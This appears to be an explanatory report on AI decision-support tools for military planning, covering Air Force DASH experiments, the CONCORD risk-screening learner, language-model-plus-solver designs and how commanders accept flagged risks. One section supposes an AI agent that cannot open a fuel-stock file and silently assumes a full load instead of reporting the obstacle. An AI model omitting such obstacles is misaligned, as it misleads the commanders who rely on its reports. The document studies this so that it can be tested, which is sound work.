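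These flags differ from CADET's, which were calculated. An agent may flag a weakness that no rule covers, such as a plan's dependence on a single port, but it may also overlook a simple double booking. The planned simulations would help with faults that can be calculated.

How reliable an unflagged plan is depends on how many faulty plans the agents miss. Suppose 50 of 100 plans contain a serious fault, and the agents catch 90% of the faulty plans and raise no false alarms. Five of the 55 unflagged plans are then faulty, or about 9%. If the agents catch only 70%, 15 of the 65 unflagged plans are faulty, or about 23%. Testers could measure the catch rate by planting known faults in sound plans.

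The available performance figure comes from a vendor advertisement, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which links Thunderforge to a 36% cut in planning time. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show whether the resulting plans were feasible.

### How many machine plans were viable

The US Air Force has published more useful figures from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments it has run in Las Vegas since 2025. Software teams build planning tools in about two weeks and compare them with military crews.

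In the second experiment, in July 2025, the tools matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that AI produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, said that some of the AI options were not completely viable, and that their errors were subtle.

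In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds that would block the sensor's view. Neither backtracking nor flagging would catch this error if the tool has no data on clouds. If it has the data, one extra check would catch the error every time.

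The official report fits that explanation. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as people, and one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to more than 90%. At least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations therefore had a common cause. A person who spotted it could have fixed hundreds of plans at once instead of correcting the same error in each plan.

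The staff could hardly have corrected them individually anyway. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one officer would need almost 17 hours to check 6,000 of them. A tool this fast needs an automatic check, or the staff will look at only a small sample of its output.

The third experiment, in September 2025, tested complete courses of action. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that judges found 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. People took about 19 minutes and the AI tools less than one. More than half the human plans were therefore also faulty, and the faults in a hurried crew's written plan are not flagged either.

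The comparison put the human crews at a disadvantage, however. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said the organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the people, unlike the computers, forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its software could read them. In a real operation, someone would have to keep doing that as the situation changed.

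The 97% figure is also the best result among seven teams, and Henley does not report the other teams' rates or the number of plans. Picking the best result favours tools that were lucky. If all seven tools had a true success rate of 90% and the judges examined 30 plans from each, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one tool scored 29 (97%) or better.

The experiment hardly tested whether the tools could now deal with clouds, because the simulation did not fully include weather and the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

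In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of those steps in an experiment called MASH. Henley (2026) explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one tool recommended possible actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and a third added the supporting units. A captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one.

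Errors can add up in such a chain. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. The last tool may also build a sensible plan around an unsuitable weapon. Ohlund said data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an official account of another DASH experiment in July 2026, describes software that assessed each run in real time but does not report what share of plans were viable.

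### CONCORD: a tool that can recommend standing down

CONCORD, a research system from November 2026, excludes plans that seem too likely to break a limit. Unlike a tool that always returns a plan, it can recommend that the aircraft stay on the ground. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, tested it on simulated air strikes.

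Each plan has six parts: when to attack the air defences, which corridor the strike aircraft fly, which corridor the aircraft attacking the defences fly, which weapons to use, whether to send decoys, and how many defences may survive before the strike aircraft turn back. The combinations give 8,640 possible plans. A mission counts as a violation if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, if a surviving aircraft returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if a crewed aircraft enters closed airspace. Each scenario has only four or six crewed aircraft, so losing even one counts as a violation.

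The researchers allowed violations in at most 5% of missions, and used a small example to show that this limit can mean different things. A planner faces two equally likely situations, A and B. A risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 and causes a violation 60% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and never causes a violation in A, but causes one 10% of the time in B. Deferring the attack earns 0.3 and never causes a violation.

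| How the planner applies the limit | Choice in A | Choice in B | Average reward | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| 5% on average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| 5% in each situation | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |
| 5% in each situation, cautious plan not yet proven | Defer | Defer | 0.30 | 0% |

A limit on average risk does little to protect a crew in situation B, whose risk is twice the stated level. In the last row, the planner has not yet collected enough evidence about the cautious plan. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan causes violations at most 5% of the time takes at least 59 trials without a violation. A plan with a true violation rate of 5% would have a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of passing all 59. A planner that avoids every plan it is unsure about never runs those trials.

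HardNet-PPO, the researchers' own method, starts with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that adjusts a policy to earn more reward. Before the policy chooses a plan, the program removes strike corridors whose planned route crosses closed airspace, which it can calculate in advance. Five small neural networks, trained on earlier missions, then predict how likely each remaining plan is to cause a violation. If any of them predicts more than a 5% chance, the program sets the probability of choosing that plan to zero. The policy can always choose to stand down.

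During training, the program has to try some plans outside this set to learn which are safe. To limit these trials, it stops exploring in a scenario for about 20 missions after a violation there. In the last quarter of training, it stops exploring altogether and uses the results to adjust its risk thresholds. The researchers call the remaining plans "certified", but this means only that the plans passed a statistical screen, which doesn't guarantee that they are safe.

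The researchers trained HardNet-PPO and six other learners on five scenarios, which included attacks on an air base, an air-defence battalion and a coastal bunker. Each learner had 8,000 training missions and started afresh three times from different random seeds. The researchers tested every trained policy on 200 new missions per scenario, or 3,000 for each learner. They evaluated both the plan with the highest probability under the policy and plans drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities, as a tool might do to offer alternatives.

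| Learner | Violations, recommended plans | Violations, drawn plans | Reward, recommended plans | Missions deferred, recommended plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without limits | 44.2% | 42.9% | 0.686 | 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit on average | 0.4% | 5.8% | 0.581 | 26.7% |
| HardNet-PPO, limit in each scenario | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.574 | 26.3% |

Of the 1,325 violations by the unconstrained learner, 1,000 were flights through closed airspace. Its reward did not account for closed airspace, and the forbidden corridors earned slightly higher rewards than the open ones it had found. A planner who saw only the rewards would have thought these plans were excellent.

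Other learners met the limit on average but far exceeded it in one scenario. One version trained with the CPO method caused violations in 3.4% of its missions overall, but in 17% of its attacks on the air base. HardNet-PPO was the only learner whose measured rate stayed within 5% in every scenario and training run for both kinds of plan. PPO-Lagrangian met this standard only for recommended plans. HardNet-PPO also caused the fewest violations during training, in about 4% of missions.

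### "None exists" and "none certified yet"

The weakness of this design appeared in the scenario with the air-defence battalion. Two of the three HardNet-PPO policies recommended standing down, but the third found a low-level route and destroyed targets without any violations in 200 test missions. All three had learned with the same method from the same number of missions.

The training records show why the runs differed. In the two unsuccessful runs, the program sent the strike aircraft in on only 58 and 64 of the 1,200 missions in which it could explore, and nearly all of these ended in violations. Each violation paused exploration, so the program never collected the 59 clean trials. In the successful run, the program happened to reach the safe route early in its exploration.

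Bagci and colleagues therefore distinguish standing down because no acceptable plan exists from standing down because the program has not yet certified one. More simulation can help only in the second case. A solver can report whether it proved that no plan exists or ran out of time. CONCORD's recommendation to stand down looks the same in both cases, so a commander who took it as proof that no plan existed would have cancelled a feasible attack.

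A plan can also pass the risk screen without being useful. Against the coastal bunker, one HardNet-PPO policy sent the aircraft on a route that caused no violations but destroyed nothing, because it did not send anyone to attack the air defences. An unconstrained policy used the same corridor while attacking the defences, and destroyed 87% of the target value, also without violations. The Army's definition requires a feasible course of action to accomplish the mission. CONCORD's limits did not include that test, and the certified plan would have failed it.

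CONCORD also hides options that a commander might want. In situation B, the cautious plan exceeds the limit by five percentage points but earns more than twice the reward of deferring. A commander who urgently needed the target destroyed might accept the 10% risk. When it recommends standing down, the program could also show the best excluded plan, the plan's predicted risk and the number of similar missions behind the prediction. A commander who saw that the plan was excluded after 300 missions, 30 of them with violations, would have reason to look for another plan or accept the risk, but would have reason to run more simulations if it was excluded after four.

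The experiment used one simulator and no human planners, and the researchers list a trial with planning staff as future work. The limits on the plans were also easier to state than many of an army staff's, because an aircraft either enters closed airspace or does not, whereas a 3:1 force ratio is a rule of thumb.

### Pairing a language model with a solver

A system can use a language model to interpret the commander's text and a solver to search for a feasible plan. Take the battalion from the earlier example, which cannot start seizing a hill before H+0:30 and needs 90 minutes. The commander writes that a second battalion should attack past the hill after it falls, and no later than H+1:30. The language model turns this into four constraints: the earliest start, the duration, the order of the two tasks and the deadline. The solver finds that the hill cannot fall before H+2:00 and returns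 the four constraints as a minimal conflict set. The language model then explains the conflict in a sentence or two, and the commander decides which constraint to loosen.

If the system displays only plans that the solver has approved, the language model cannot override a conflict the solver finds. But it can still record a constraint incorrectly before the solver starts. Suppose it records that the attack must start after the seizure starts, instead of after the seizure ends. The seizure starts at H+0:30 and the attack at H+1:30, so the solver finds no conflict and returns a plan. The solver has checked the plan against the wrong constraint, and its approval may make the officer less likely to look for the mistake.

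If the screen displayed the recorded constraints beside the commander's own sentences, an officer could spot the wrong verb in a list of four. With several hundred tasks, the staff might have to check only the constraints that came from the commander's text and rely on tested rules for the rest. A language model explaining a conflict between four constraints could leave one out, so the screen should also show the solver's original list.

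In a simpler arrangement, the language model writes the plan and an ordinary program checks it. The officers at the Army staff college entered the phase, map grid, unit, task and purpose in each row of their matrix. A short program could search those rows for a unit that appears in two distant places in the same phase. The system could return any violations to the language model for another attempt and, after a few rounds, show the best plan with the remaining violations marked. This would combine CADET's flags with some search, although repeated failures would not prove that no feasible plan exists.

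### When a model leaves out an obstacle

Some obstacles arise while the model is working, before there is a plan to check. Suppose an AI agent has to look up a battalion's fuel stock but cannot open the file. It could report the problem, or assume the battalion has a full load and carry on. If it assumes a full load, a checker that uses that figure finds no violation.

A new version of a model could write better plans but be worse at reporting such problems, so the staff would have to test the reporting separately. Testers could remove a file that the task requires and see whether the model mentions that it is missing.

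As a safeguard, the software around the model can record every file the agent tries to open and display "fuel stock not found" next to the battalion's tasks, whether or not the model mentions it.

### The same conflict in five designs

Suppose a plan needs one artillery battery to be in two places at nine o'clock. The table compares what a commander would receive and what the commander could conclude without a warning.

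| Design | What the commander receives | What no warning means |
|---|---|---|
| CADET | A complete plan with one task marked | CADET's rules found no conflict |
| Language model alone | A complete plan that may use the battery twice | Very little |
| Language model with AI critics | A plan and any weaknesses the critics found | Depends on how many faults they usually miss |
| Risk screen like CONCORD's | A different plan, or advice to stand down | The predicted risk is within the limit |
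| Language model with a solver | A different plan, or the constraints that clash | The recorded constraints hold, if the translation was correct |

A fast planning tool can also discard useful plans. CADET's designers assumed that an officer would look at one plan and decide what to do about its violations. A tool that produces 300 options can discard every option with a violation and still have plenty left. It could reject an attack at a force ratio of 2.9:1 that the commander would gladly have accepted, along with plans that put a battery in two places at once. To prevent this, the tool could reserve a place on its short list for the best plan that breaks a single constraint, and name the constraint.

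## Who may accept a flagged risk, and what happens to the warning

Someone has to decide whether to accept the risks flagged in a plan, whatever kind of program produced it. Kott and colleagues imagine a user who accepts a risk "in order to achieve my objective". The objective is normally the commander's, but the user in their account is usually a staff planner, who finishes the plan and then presents it to the commander. The commander may be entitled to accept the risk when the planner is not.

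### What makes an acceptance sound

In the earlier example, a second battalion has to drive past a hill 30 minutes before the first battalion finishes taking it. Suppose a planner sees the flag and accepts the overlap. If the program overestimates how long the fight will take, there is no danger and the planner should correct the estimate. If the flag is accurate, the planner still needs to know what the overlap would do. The planner cannot tell from the 30-minute figure that the enemy on the hill has anti-tank missiles.

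Understanding the danger does not entitle the planner to accept it. The soldiers of the second battalion will be under fire, and they have no part in the decision. Armies leave such decisions to commanders partly because a commander is accountable for those soldiers afterwards, whereas a planner who clears a flag and goes off shift is accountable for very little.

The harm may also fall outside the commander's own unit. Suppose a brigade leaves a road unguarded to strengthen its attack, and the neighbouring brigade's fuel trucks use that road. The brigade commander can accept danger to the brigade, but the division commander is responsible for both brigades and should decide about the trucks. The US Army manual *Risk Management* (2021) has a similar rule that commanders need their superior's approval to accept any risk that might imperil the superior's mission.

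### Limits that a commander can and cannot waive

CADET's designers sorted violations by subject (time, supply and force ratio). Anyone deciding whether to accept a violation also needs to know where the limit comes from.

| Source of the limit | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fact | A battery cannot fire from two places at once | Nobody |
| Prudence | Attack only at 3:1 or better | The commander, within the risk that superiors allow |
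| Higher command | Do not fire beyond this line before noon | The headquarters that gave the order |
| Law | Do not attack civilians | Nobody in the chain of command |

The same time constraint could have any of these sources. Suppose an attack must start at least 40 minutes after an earlier event. That event could be the battalion's departure, because the drive takes 40 minutes; a refuelling stop, because the commander wants time to check the vehicles; an air strike, because division has ordered everyone to keep clear; or a warning to villagers, who need time to leave. CADET did not store the reason for a time constraint, so a plan with a 30-minute gap would break it in the same way in all four cases.

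If the drive takes 40 minutes, the attack will start ten minutes late even if the officer accepts the violation, and every task that depends on the attack will have the wrong time. For such a conflict, a program should let the officer choose which task to delay or drop instead of offering an "accept" button.

The commander can shorten the vehicle check, but only division can shorten the wait after the air strike. The US Army manual warns staffs that restrictions from a higher headquarters can increase risk, and it says subordinate commanders should tell their superiors when they cannot accomplish the mission within those restrictions.

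A commander's willingness to take risks does not settle whether the villagers get enough warning. The law of armed conflict requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Thirty minutes might be enough for a few farmhouses but far too little for a hospital, and a military lawyer can advise on whether the warning is sufficient.

The same body of law forbids attacks on civilians. It also forbids an attack on a military target if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No commander of any rank may approve an attack that fails this test, although commanders have to judge what is excessive, and that judgment can look like ordinary risk acceptance.

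The Army manual lists "unacceptable collateral damage" among its examples of catastrophic outcomes, alongside the loss of major equipment. A staff that relied on the risk rating alone might treat an unlawful attack as a high risk that a sufficiently senior officer could accept. The manual's preface rules this out because it requires commanders to ensure that their soldiers follow the law of armed conflict and gives law precedence over Army doctrine.

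Kott and colleagues do not distinguish these sources when they describe a user accepting a risk. The published sample of CADET's input also has no entry for civilians, so an unflagged CADET plan was no evidence that an attack was lawful.

### Who may accept how much

Under the manual, staffs rate each danger by its probability and its severity, and look up the result in a table:

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
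|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The staff then proposes precautions, which the manual calls controls, and rates the residual risk, the risk that would remain if units took those precautions. Each commander sets a risk tolerance for subordinates, such as "medium". A leader who cannot bring the residual risk within that tolerance must pass the decision to the next level of command. The person who decides should have the authority to accept the risk and the resources to reduce it.

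*The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program* (2023), a US Army regulation, leaves the heads of major commands to publish who may accept each level of risk, so no single list applies throughout the Army. Two policies for Army bases, neither about combat, show how much the rules can vary. USAG Fort Jackson's *USAG Policy 04 Commander Risk Management and Risk Acceptance Authority* assigns low risks to division chiefs, moderate risks to directors, high risks to the garrison commander and extremely high risks to the commanding general. At USAG Fort Huachuca, the garrison commander may accept low, medium and high risks.

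Under the manual, staff officers find dangers and propose controls, and the commander decides. The executive officer or chief of staff decides only when the commander is absent. A planner who accepts a serious violation alone is therefore doing the commander's job, unless the commander has already given guidance that covers it.

Commanders should also accept a risk only after they have avoided or eliminated what they can and mitigated what remains. Major Courtney Zimmerman's *The Application of the U.S. Army RM Process is Broken* (Fort Leonard Wood, December 2024) lists these as the four responses in current Army doctrine. Under the manual, leaders should likewise accept no unnecessary risk, such as one that needlessly endangers lives.

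Leaving two clashing tasks in a plan is an unnecessary risk if a free battery could take over one of them. But CADET mostly did not search for such repairs, so its flag did not show whether the risk was necessary. A commander could therefore follow the Army's rule only if an officer had looked for a repair by hand.

The rating table does not help much with force ratios, because the US Army regulation counts one or more deaths as catastrophic. By CADET's formula, a battalion of 900 that loses 36 people in an attack at 3:1, the planning minimum, would lose about 42 at 2:1. Some of the casualties in either attack would almost certainly be deaths, so the table gives both plans the same rating, extremely high.

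The manual's text, unlike its table, defines extremely high risk as an expected loss of the ability to accomplish the mission. Either attack might well succeed, so an officer who went by the text could rate it lower than one who went by the table. The table is better suited to vehicle accidents and training injuries, where any death is a failure. The manual acknowledges that experience and technical competence matter more than "any set of alphanumeric codes".

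Accepting flags one at a time can also hide the total risk a commander has taken. Suppose a plan has 12 violations, each with an independent 5% chance of ruining the operation. Each risk may look tolerable, but the chance that at least one ruins the operation is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The manual partly addresses this by requiring an overall rating at least as high as the worst single danger and allowing a commander to set it higher when many small dangers combine.

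### From the planner's screen to the company

CADET warned planners of a conflict by highlighting it on their screen. Moving the task to a free battery resolved the conflict. Loosening the time constraint in the outline would also clear the warning, but the battalion would be as late as before. Neither finished plan would show a warning, and the published accounts mention no record of the violations a planner had cleared, so the commander may never learn that there was a choice to make.

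Warnings left after editing still have to be included in the briefing. The manual advises staffs to list the dangers with the highest residual risk first, and a course of action statement may end with a paragraph on risk. But Zimmerman, who heads a department of instruction at an Army school, writes that leaders seldom specifically address the risk to the force or to the mission, and that the process "is not working effectively". He presents no survey or figures, so this is one experienced officer's judgement. He recommends tying each risk to a phase of the operation and to a decision the commander must make.

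The warning can disappear again when the staff writes the order. Under the US Army manual, orders should clearly describe significant dangers, but the commander decides whether to attach the completed risk worksheet, the form on which staffs record dangers, precautions and ratings. The manual describes attaching it as a best practice for company-sized and smaller units.

In the hill example, the planner's screen might show that the second attack starts 30 minutes too early. The briefing might mention "some overlap at the hill", and the order might give only the time, H+1:30. A company commander who read that order would have no reason to ask for smoke to hide the vehicles from the missile crews.

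The missing information also matters for what soldiers report back to headquarters. Under the manual, every soldier should report changes in risk. But if headquarters accepted the overlap because artillery was supposed to keep the missile crews under cover, and the company does not know that, a soldier who sees a crew preparing to fire may not realise that the reason for accepting the risk no longer holds.

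A short warning can be useful. The manual's sample company order rates the risk of friendly fire as low and gives the reasons in one line: good communications and good conditions for thermal sights. A platoon leader who loses radio contact can see at once that the rating no longer applies.

The handwritten Dagger matrix kept its warning, "Accept risk with no TCF", so units in the rear area could know that no reserve force was protecting them. But the entry did not record who accepted the risk, what the staff feared or what should happen if the enemy appeared. A fuller entry, still short enough for a matrix cell, might read: "No force guards the rear until H+3. Division commander accepts. If enemy helicopters cross the river, the reserve company moves to the supply base."

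### Warnings that people stop heeding

Hospitals have studied repeated warnings more closely than armies have. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or already taking it, or that it interacts with another drug. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors and other staff overrode 73.3% of these three types of alert.

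That figure alone does not show carelessness, because if 70 of every 100 alerts were pointless, a perfect doctor would override 70 of them. Nanji and colleagues therefore also assessed the reasons for the overrides, and judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. They judged nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts appropriate, but very few when the software had suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

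A military staff could learn from reviewing overrides separately for each type of flag, because an average override rate would hide problems with particular types. If officers almost always have a good reason to override one type, the developers should correct or remove the rule behind it. If officers routinely override another type without a good reason, the developers should make it more prominent.

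The comparison is limited because a doctor sees a few alerts about one patient at a time, many times a day, while a planner sees all the flags in a plan at once. But a planner can also run short of attention. The retired officer who edited CADET's plans for the blind grading spent about 20 minutes on each. If a plan had 40 flags, that would allow 30 seconds per flag and leave no time for the rest of the plan.

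People can also become used to a danger that they examine carefully each time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found such damage as early as the second flight. They analysed it and concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, so the flights continued. As more shuttles returned safely, the engineers came to see the damage as normal.

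Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the safety rules, and the amount of damage they considered acceptable grew in steps that each seemed reasonable. She rejected the common explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. Their managers reversed the advice, and NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the objection.

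A division could become used to an unguarded rear area in the same way. Suppose the enemy raids the rear in one operation out of ten. A division that leaves it unguarded five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no raid. By the sixth operation, the staff may be copying "accept risk" from the previous matrix. The manual describes how units similarly enforce precautions against roadside bombs strictly at first, then neglect them after a long period without incidents. It also warns planners against reusing old risk assessments without thinking.

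Battles differ from one another more than shuttle flights do, so a staff has fewer chances to get used to exactly the same fault, but also less evidence for judging whether an accepted risk was as small as it seemed.

### When the program makes the trade

If the program resolves every conflict and presents a clean plan, that plan can contain a risk that nobody with authority has accepted, as in the earlier example where the penalty weights led a solver to choose the weaker attack. People may ignore a flag, but it at least gives the commander, the next shift or a later investigator something to ask about.

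This is a strong reply to critics of flagging, but it assumes that somebody considers the flag. If a planner clears 40 flags in a few minutes, nobody has decided anything then either. The record may even be misleading, because it shows that a named officer accepted a risk the officer never thought about.

Automatic trades are also easier to defend if the commander has set their limits beforehand. A commander might allow the program to delay supporting tasks by up to 15 minutes, but not to reduce the force ratio of the main attack. The program could then make small trades within those limits and list each trade it made. Commanders already set similar tolerances for their subordinates.

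The US military is still working out how much to delegate to software. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said in October that US Army Cyber Command was reconsidering daily and weekly what AI agents could do on their own and what needed a human in the loop (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A planning aid is not a weapon, so it could conceal a trade-off between delay and casualties without breaching that directive.

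### Keeping the decision attached to the plan

Ranking the flags is the easiest remedy. An officer with 20 minutes who spends 15 of them on the five most serious flags can give each of those three minutes instead of 30 seconds. The program could count the later tasks that depend on each flagged task and rank the flags by that number as well as by expected losses. It should list physical impossibilities and possible legal problems separately, because nobody can accept them and a slightly low fuel reserve should not distract the officer from them. Ranking can still mislead, since a program without information about an operation's purpose may put the most important flag at the bottom.

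Recording a reason for each acceptance lets others check the decision later. Nanji and colleagues could judge whether overrides were appropriate because they had the doctors' reasons. SPIFe, NASA's planning tool, saved such reasons with the plan. But if each reason takes a minute to write, 40 flags take 40 minutes, twice as long as the officer in the CADET trial spent on the whole plan. People under that pressure would probably enter a stock phrase such as "commander's intent" for every flag. A tool could require a written reason only for the highest-ranked flags and automatically save the other flags, along with any change the planner made to clear them.

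Requiring a more senior signature for greater risks gives the decision to someone with the authority to make it, and can also remove the risk. A brigade commander who asks division to approve an over-committed battery may get a second battery instead. This is a good reason for the policy at USAG Fort Huachuca, which ties accepting a risk to owning the resources needed to correct it.

Requiring more senior approval for higher risks causes delay and tempts people to underrate them. At USAG Fort Jackson, the organiser of an event needs the garrison commander's approval for a high risk but only a director's for a moderate one, so a hurried organiser has a reason to choose "moderate". A planning aid could reduce this temptation by calculating the rating and recording any change an officer makes to it. In a fast-moving battle there may be no time to consult anyone, so the senior commander would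 have to set limits on acceptable risk in advance.

An acceptance should lapse when the facts behind it change. Suppose a commander accepts an attack at 2:1, and enemy reinforcements then reduce the ratio to 1.5:1. The program should store the ratio the commander accepted and reopen the question if the ratio falls below, say, 1.8:1. If it simply hid accepted flags, it would hide the new danger too. Without the margin, each small change in the estimates would bring the flag back, and the staff would soon learn to ignore it.

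Under the US Army regulation, a technical centre keeps a database of departures lasting more than 60 days from explosives and chemical-agent safety standards. At least every five years, it checks whether the departures approved at the highest levels are still necessary and whether their risk assessments are current. A battle plan would need the same kind of review, but within hours.

The Challenger case shows that signatures and records are not enough. In 1985 NASA made the seal problem a formal bar to launching, and a manager then filed a waiver for every later flight, including Challenger's last. A tool could at least show a commander that the staff had accepted the same risk in the previous six plans, and whether anyone had tried to fix it since.

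After an operation, reviewers should compare the flagged risks that commanders accepted with what happened. They should judge each decision on what the commander knew at the time, because leaving a rear area unguarded may have been a bad decision even if nobody attacked it. Reviewers should also come from outside the unit. The Army requires members of its boards that investigate serious accidents to come from outside the battalion involved and to have no personal interest in the outcome.

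Staffs can practise some of this before a war. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection, to keep officers from relying too heavily on AI. The organisers could also plant ten serious violations in a plan and, after the orders go out, ask the company commanders which ones they know about.
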